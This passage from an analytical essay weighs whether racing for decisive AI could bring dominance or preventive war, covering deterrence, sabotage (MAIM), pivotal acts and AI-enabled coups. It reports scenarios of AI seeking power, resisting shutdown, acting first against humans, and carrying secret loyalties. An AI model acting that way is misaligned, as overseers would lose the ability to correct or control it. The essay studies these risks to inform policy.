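3. The leader can turn a large lead into military, economic or political dominance.
4. Rivals cannot copy the technology or block its use in time.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. If each has a 70% chance, that falls to 24%. People who find every claim plausible can therefore still disagree widely about the conclusion.

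### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see this as an early stage of the process Bostrom described. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

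The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a narrower estimate for software. Recent improvements in AI software have had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. If AI took over the research, software might improve three to six times as fast, which would shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

Sceptics reply that research and design are only part of the work. According to Sytsma's sources, bringing a chip factory into use takes 2.5 to 6.5 years, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, with eight years for research and design and two for building and testing. If AI does the research and design 100 times faster, the project still takes about two years and one month. That is less than five times faster, and even instant research and design could not make the project more than five times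 faster unless building and testing also sped up.

AI and robots might do that too, but they would first need factories of their own. The case for rapid self-improvement is much stronger for software than for weapons or industry, because improving software takes fewer physical steps.

### Would a lead grow or shrink?

A head start of the same length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose Red follows the same path as Blue, six months behind. If software quality doubles every six months, Blue's software is twice as good as Red's. If it doubles every two months, Blue's is eight times as good, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an essay from 2025, goes further and argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage "can only grow as time goes on".

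Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI lets a country turn its output directly into more labour, a bigger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. Take two countries with outputs of 60 and 40, and let *k* be 1/1,200. The larger economy is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at first, twice its size after ten years and six times its size after eighteen. After twenty years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over.

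Smaller countries could prevent this by trading with one another as a single bloc. Forethought therefore thinks the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise could take the American share to about 70%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and considers whether it could again widen the gap between leading countries and the rest. The precedent is mixed, because the United States and Germany copied British methods and had overtaken Britain in industry by the First World War.

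The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. They can learn from published results, train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, take apart the leader's robots, or spy. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for a group of allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips.

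Theft of AI secrets has been hard to prevent so far. Miles Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection published by RAND, mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of Google's trade secrets in 2024. However, a reply on LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal rate, a secret that took one month to leak would be out of date by more than eight years of normal progress. This argument is weaker if spies steal the AI system itself, because a thief who can run the leader's model also gains a fast researcher, limited mainly by the thief's supply of computers.

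Sytsma simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times to find out when a lead lasts. The leader started 3 to 24 months ahead, and factors such as how fast technology spreads and how much income each side reinvests in hardware varied randomly. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of those cases, 96% involved a technology gap that fed its own growth, and nearly all the rest came from the leader using its extra income to buy more hardware.

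These shares are not forecasts. Sytsma varied the gap's own yearly tendency to grow or shrink uniformly from −0.30 to +0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that a technology gap would tend to widen on its own. The upper limit has no historical precedent and depends on guesses, such as that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain in research speed despite copying.

The simulation is more useful for comparing causes. Sytsma tested strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. They prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of those with it. Whether rivals could respond in time therefore depends heavily on whether AI becomes self-improving.

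A rival can also match the leader's AI without matching its economy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to equal the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. An essay introducing Sytsma's study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that this does not prove the Chinese and American economies will converge, because wealth also depends on how widely each country uses AI and how much hardware it can build.

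### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even an enormous economic lead would not by itself let one country command another. In the RAND collection, political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

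To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The table summarises the main threats to retaliation and Fearon's answers.

| Threat | What the attacker would need | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Sensors that locate every submarine at sea, and weapons that reach them all at about the same time | Use decoys, or move submarines to closed waters such as Lake Baikal |
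| Finding mobile launchers | The location of every launcher, and a way to tell real ones from fakes | Add decoys and hidden stocks of weapons |
| Missile defence | Interception of almost every warhead, including ones that change course | Build more missiles, smuggle bombs in, or send them by underwater drone |
| Attacks on command systems | A way into isolated networks, and a second attack before the defender repairs them | Isolate the networks more strictly and use printed codes |

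*The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon people will ever have made. Aschenbrenner believes it could find hidden nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), take this possibility seriously but are unsure. Physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise reaches a distant sensor through churning water, and better analysis cannot recover noise that doesn't reach the sensor.

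On land, AI would have to combine satellite images, radio signals and other data into one accurate picture. Fearon cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that this problem may be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender adds decoys. The attacker would also need to succeed everywhere at once. Suppose the defender has ten submarines and forty launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 61% chance of destroying all fifty. The chances might not be independent, since one discovery could expose every submarine. But even with AI, the attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand.

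A perfect missile defence would not solve the problem either, because a bomb can be delivered without a missile. Fearon asks why a state that can't keep drugs out should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. He also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for its raid on Russian bombers. Disabling command systems would probably work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

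Some of the defences would themselves be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a government afraid of AI-guided assassination might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone regularly stops it. Either measure would revive the Cold War risks of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore secure retaliation would carry risks. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about each side fearing the other's first strike in a severe crisis.

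Fearon makes a strong case that cleverness alone could not disarm a large nuclear power. His case is weaker on timing, because a defender needs years to build new submarines or hide new weapons, and AI might improve faster. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds, though he considers such a power fanciful. He argues that no policy could ever be good enough if a debater may give AI any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

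Nuclear deterrence also protects only some countries and some interests. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and threats to use them are believable only when a country's vital interests are at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country that lost an AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer project military power around the world. If China won, for example, it might dominate the South China Sea without threatening American cities. The winner would have far more power than any state has today, though less than Bostrom's definition requires.

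### Who would hold the power?

Saying that "the United States" or "China" would win leaves open which people would control the AI. A government might own the leading system or take control of it from a company. Forethought considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". A company's leaders would depend on a state for electricity, land and legal protection, and officials could seize the company's computers if they saw the danger in time.

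A small group might instead use AI to take over its own government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites. The group could include heads of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI project. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Davidson, lists three ways this could happen. AI systems in the government or army might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have secret loyalties built into them, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems.

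In the past, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them could refuse. Machines that do the same jobs would remove that obstacle. American missile crews present a milder form of this problem, because a launch can go ahead even if only a minority of them agree. Fearon's main objection would not apply to a seizure from within, because a country's nuclear weapons do not deter its own leaders. The interview's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over thirty years is a judgement, since no such coup has ever happened.

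The AI might also keep the power for itself, which was Bostrom's main concern. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs his argument and identifies two of its premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues. If they are right, the country that develops decisive AI first might lose control to it.

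### The pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first developer of AGI would have to use its lead to carry out a "pivotal act", a single act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. He argues that an AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that even a careful developer could not prevent this just by keeping its own system safe. Chips are widespread and methods keep improving, so he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can.

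His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not recommend this, and that it slightly overstates how much power a pivotal act would take. He also argues that any AI able to stop every other project would be powerful enough to be dangerous unless its designers had made it safe. Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, and have not found one. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that none exists.

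Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one eventually. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first developer should therefore plan to shut down the others by force. He expects the plan itself to do harm long before anyone could carry it out. Other companies would learn of it from former employees and fear for their property and even their safety. They would then race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy would struggle to trust one another. If they got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

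Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. He suggests that a company could instead show its most alarming results to respected outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this into a proposal for many institutions to change course together through a series of smaller steps.

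Yudkowsky doubts that Critch's proposal would be any gentler. In a comment on it, he asks what violence its supporters would use against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He says he chose the image of burning chips to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that being vague about a plan only makes it seem less frightening. This is a fair challenge to any worldwide ban, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about the harm done by secret plans. Others can comply with a rule that a government publishes and enforces, but a company that secretly prepares sabotage gives them a reason to prepare for an attack.

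A pivotal act resembles an American president's order to launch nuclear weapons in that one person or a small group could do something irreversible based on a belief that may be wrong. The president might act on the belief that an attack was under way, while a developer would have to believe both that a rival's AI was about to become catastrophic and that its own AI would do exactly what it was told. If the developer had a 90% chance of being right about each, and the two were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one belief was wrong. If several developers had the same ability, the unilateralist's curse would add to the risk, because the most confident of them could act without the others' agreement.

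A pivotal act is also harder to assess than the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons exist, governments know from tests roughly what they would destroy, and the president's authority to use them is well established. Nobody knows whether any AI could disable the world's chips, no law gives a company the right to try, and an AI, unlike a missile, could adopt goals of its own. But a developer would probably have much longer to decide than a president facing a reported attack. Yudkowsky expects the first developer to have between six months and three years before somebody else builds a dangerous system. That would be enough time to show the evidence to people outside the company, as Critch proposes.

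## Would a race for decisive AI create the same pressure to strike?

A government could start a war over decisive AI because of a mistaken belief. If its leaders think that a rival is about to gain lasting dominance, they may want to attack the rival's AI programme while they still can. Such an attack would be preventive, because the danger it is meant to stop is months or years away.

In a missile crisis, leaders are tempted to strike first when an attack seems imminent, so a rival can calm them by keeping its bombers on the ground. Grounding bombers does little to calm leaders who fear a rival's AI, because they are worried about what the rival will be able to do next year.

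### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney imagines two countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war between them, both do better if Weakville hands over 80% of what they would fight for, because they avoid the losses from fighting. The deal can fail if they disagree about their chances, or if one cannot trust the other to keep it.

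A shift in power creates the second difficulty. Suppose the two countries are equally strong today, but AI will give Strongland a 90% chance of winning a war next year. Strongland can promise to keep sharing equally, but next year nothing will stop it from demanding more, so Weakville may prefer to fight now, while its chances are even. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think preventive war is particularly plausible if a country developing AGI cannot credibly promise not to dominate others with it.

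Leaders also have to weigh what an attack would achieve against what they might lose. Suppose Red counts a general nuclear war as a loss of 100 and domination by Blue as a loss of 80. Attacking Blue's data centres carries a 20% risk of general war. If no such war follows, the attack halves the chance that Blue becomes dominant. If Red puts that chance at 30% without an attack, the expected loss is 24 from waiting and about 30 from attacking. At 60%, the figures are 48 and about 39. Attacking has the lower expected loss once the chance exceeds about 42%. But if the attack would cut Blue's chance of dominance by only a tenth, Red does better to wait even at 60%.

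### When would a state attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers three ways a preventive war could start and judges the probability low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their revised report in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). It lists four variables that affect the pressure to attack: the size and speed of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

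The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to expect smaller advantages. Armed forces adapt to each other during a war, and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to defeat a great power decisively.

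Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they repeat this in the revised report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. One plausible reason is that leaders who already have AGI know what it can do, while leaders without it would have to risk war based on a prediction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, even while it had a nuclear monopoly to protect.

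Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would fight over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop research that looks harmless.

But Rendall and colleagues think that leaders might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did in 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly designs a better one. A government could therefore ignore the danger for years and then become convinced of it within weeks, leaving little time to prepare milder responses or reach an understanding with its rival.

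Clark observes that this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but it also encourages the belief that makes an attack attractive.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions usually used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack it before it was finished, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited.

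Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might hide its progress, which would be difficult because such a project needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

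If rivals can steal American research, they will keep pace and the United States will gain little from the race, but if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players regularly turned to direct military conflict when they fell behind. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because the players were not risking their own cities and extremely powerful AI was a premise of the game.

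The two sides also disagree about whether rivals could agree not to race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects the other to. The table gives the illustrative scores from each paper (higher is better).

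| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Let *r* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so a country should hold back if *r* is above 1/9 (about 11%). Even imperfect inspections could then keep both countries from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for every value of *r*.

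The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, *r* would have to exceed 50%, and if it were above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the score low because a lone racer would still risk war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A leader who takes those risks less seriously would give racing alone a higher score, which could turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

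Even a leader who takes the risk of losing control seriously may race out of distrust. In another example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can prevent a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence for its own advantage would have to expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

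The threatened attacks would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the rival's developers. A state could then secretly corrupt the developers' training data or make their chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that did not work, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems of data centres, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

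Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground. That would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds if nobody ever has to carry out the threat, MAIM threatens a preventive attack, and its milder forms could go on continuously.

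To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals explain in advance how they would respond to different acts. They also propose that rivals build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects.

Burdette and Demelash's advice conflicts with the proposal not to fortify. They suggest spreading AI development over several hardened data centres, with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less. In the example of Red and Blue, this could make Red wait. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that such protection would let a state pursue dominance safely, and that even a rumour of it could alarm rivals. Timing probably matters, because existing protection makes an attack less rewarding, but a half-built bunker gives a rival a reason to attack before it is complete.

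In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it.

### Would sabotage work?

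In *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), David Abecassis assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The state being deterred must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line. Its rivals must be able to describe that line clearly, detect a violation, and respond to it, and they must be willing to respond. The threatened harm must exceed the expected gain, and the state must care about that harm.

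Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, with thousands of AI systems improving AI without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. Abecassis replies that it might go faster, and that waiting for it leaves very little time to respond. He also argues that companies hand research over to AI gradually, so no single step may seem serious enough to justify an attack. The spread of AI coding agents has since strengthened this objection.

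Violations are hard to detect because even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade a rival to admit inspectors. Abecassis calls this circular because the threat is credible only if the state making it can already detect violations, which requires inspectors.

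He also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer who discovers corrupted training can return to an earlier saved version. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Sabotage that cut the pace of a two-year project by a fifth would delay it by six months. A state that hopes for permanent security would probably accept that delay. Rivals would have to threaten targets beyond the AI project to deter it, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

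Bombing might not be decisive either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates a criticism of MAIM that he and fellow RAND researchers Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made in an earlier commentary. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Their objection would be weaker if most of a rival's AI development took place in one enormous data centre.

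In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to similar ones.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, share Abecassis's doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures in time. MAIM's defenders disagree, writing in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. If a state let AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, because they too would suffer if it lost control. This is a good reason to expect wide opposition to a reckless project, but it does not show that sabotage could stop one.

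Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. But such limits would delay some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Rumours about a rival's AI

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what the software inside it can do. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both may enter a confrontation expecting to win. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires rivals to watch each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

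Outsiders could misjudge how capable a laboratory's AI is. A rival that tests only public models will underestimate a laboratory that keeps a stronger one for its own use. Counting chips will also lead a rival to underestimate developers if they find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. A dangerous model might then fall below a legal limit on computing power, which is a problem for Abecassis's early red lines, although a limit on chips would still restrict how many copies of a model a developer could run.

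Spies may know more about AI projects than the public does. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from an American AI policy institute, predicts that China will follow American projects closely because the companies' security is probably too weak to prevent it. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore have accurate information about an American model and still not find it alarming.

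A single leak could change such a judgement. In the earlier example, Red would attack once it put Blue's chance of dominance above 42%. Suppose Red's estimate is 30% when an employee of Blue's leading laboratory writes online that the laboratory's AI now designs its own successors. If Red thinks such a post is twice as likely when Blue is heading for dominance, its estimate should rise to about 46%. Newspapers then repeat the story without adding evidence. If Red mistakes one of their reports for independent confirmation of the same strength, its estimate rises to about 63%.

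Boasts can have a similar effect, and both companies and politicians have reasons to make them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called on democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Officials in Beijing can read such statements too, and may take them for a plan.

Red would probably have far more time to check the story than a president has to check a missile warning, but it would have nothing like radar to check it with. Blue's denial would be of little use, because a laboratory that did have a secret breakthrough would also deny it.

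Disclosure is more convincing when it is hard to fake. Blue could invite foreign experts to test its strongest models or let inspectors into its data centres. If the results were half as likely in a world where Blue was heading for dominance as in one where it wasn't, Red's estimate of the chance that Blue was heading for dominance would fall from 46% back to 30%. Openness can backfire, since the tests might show that the employee was right.

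Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes too much. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project would need unusually large data centres, which a government could keep separate from its military computers. They accept that this would change if developers could train such a system with much less computing power or spread the training across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect a project and report only whether it complied with the rules.

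### How do the two dangers compare?

| | Nuclear crisis | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes after a warning, days or weeks in the wider crisis | Probably weeks to years, but perhaps much less in an intelligence explosion |
| Visibility of capability | Rivals can count many weapons and observe tests | Rivals can see data centres but not what the models can do |
| Known effects | Well known from tests and two wartime bombings | Uncertain, including whether decisive power is possible |
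| Secure retaliation | Large nuclear powers have it | Depends on whether nuclear forces remain safe from AI |
| Number of deciders | Usually one leader in each of nine states | Governments and several companies |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a missile | Developers can repair early sabotage, but dominance or loss of control may be permanent |
| Can the tool escape its owner's control? | No, though accidents and unauthorised use are possible | Possibly |

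The clearest advantage of the AI case is that leaders have more time to decide. They can question a report, consult allies and try diplomacy before they act. But the pressure also lasts longer. If the risk of a preventive attack were 1% a month, the risk over three years would be about 30%. Leaders may also set themselves a deadline if they believe an attack will soon be useless, as the generals of 1914 did when they believed that mobilising late would lose the war.

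Poor visibility makes it harder to use that time well. Nuclear rivals have a rough idea of each other's arsenals and can look for missiles and submarines when they disagree. In an AI race, the most important facts may be known only inside a few companies, and even the people there may not know what their next model will be able to do.

Leaders also know what nuclear weapons do, which is why Kenneth Waltz expected them to be cautious. But one government may see AI as a commercial product while another sees it as a weapon that would end its independence. The first may then provoke the second without realising it, which is how inadvertent escalation usually starts.

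Goldstein and Salib credit the superpowers' secure ability to retaliate with keeping them out of total war. That ability should also reduce the pressure to strike in an AI race for as long as leaders trust their submarines and missiles to survive, since a rival with better AI could not destroy their country without being hit in return. If they expect AI to make those forces vulnerable, they have a reason to act while the forces still work. A data centre does not deter attack in the same way, because it cannot be used to retaliate once it has been destroyed.

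When more people can make decisions, it is more likely that one of them will cross a line. A company may start a large training run for commercial reasons without asking its government. Abecassis notes that governments may let companies continue because they fear that intervening would make them lose the race. A foreign rival could still mistake the company's decision for national policy, much as Washington and Berlin misread the conduct of each other's agents in Samoa.

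A state has options well short of war because developers can repair some kinds of sabotage. It can corrupt a training run, wait for a response and stop, which a nuclear strike does not allow. But leaders who think this makes sabotage safe may use it more readily, and a cyberattack on a power station could kill people the attacker never meant to harm. It is also harder for the attacker to stop after a failed attempt, because the outcomes it fears may be permanent.

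AI Frontiers warns that superintelligence may not stay under the control of whoever develops it. This risk gives rivals a common interest in restraint that they did not have with nuclear weapons, because the winner of the race could also be harmed by what it built. The risk also limits what a government can promise. Red might trust Blue's leaders completely and still want to stop their project, because it doubts they could control the result.

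Rendall and colleagues describe how people and a powerful AI could face a security dilemma. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the advantage, while the AI might expect them to shut it down. Both could have a reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate. Since people could probably stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, they might have to decide under much the same time pressure as leaders in a missile crisis.
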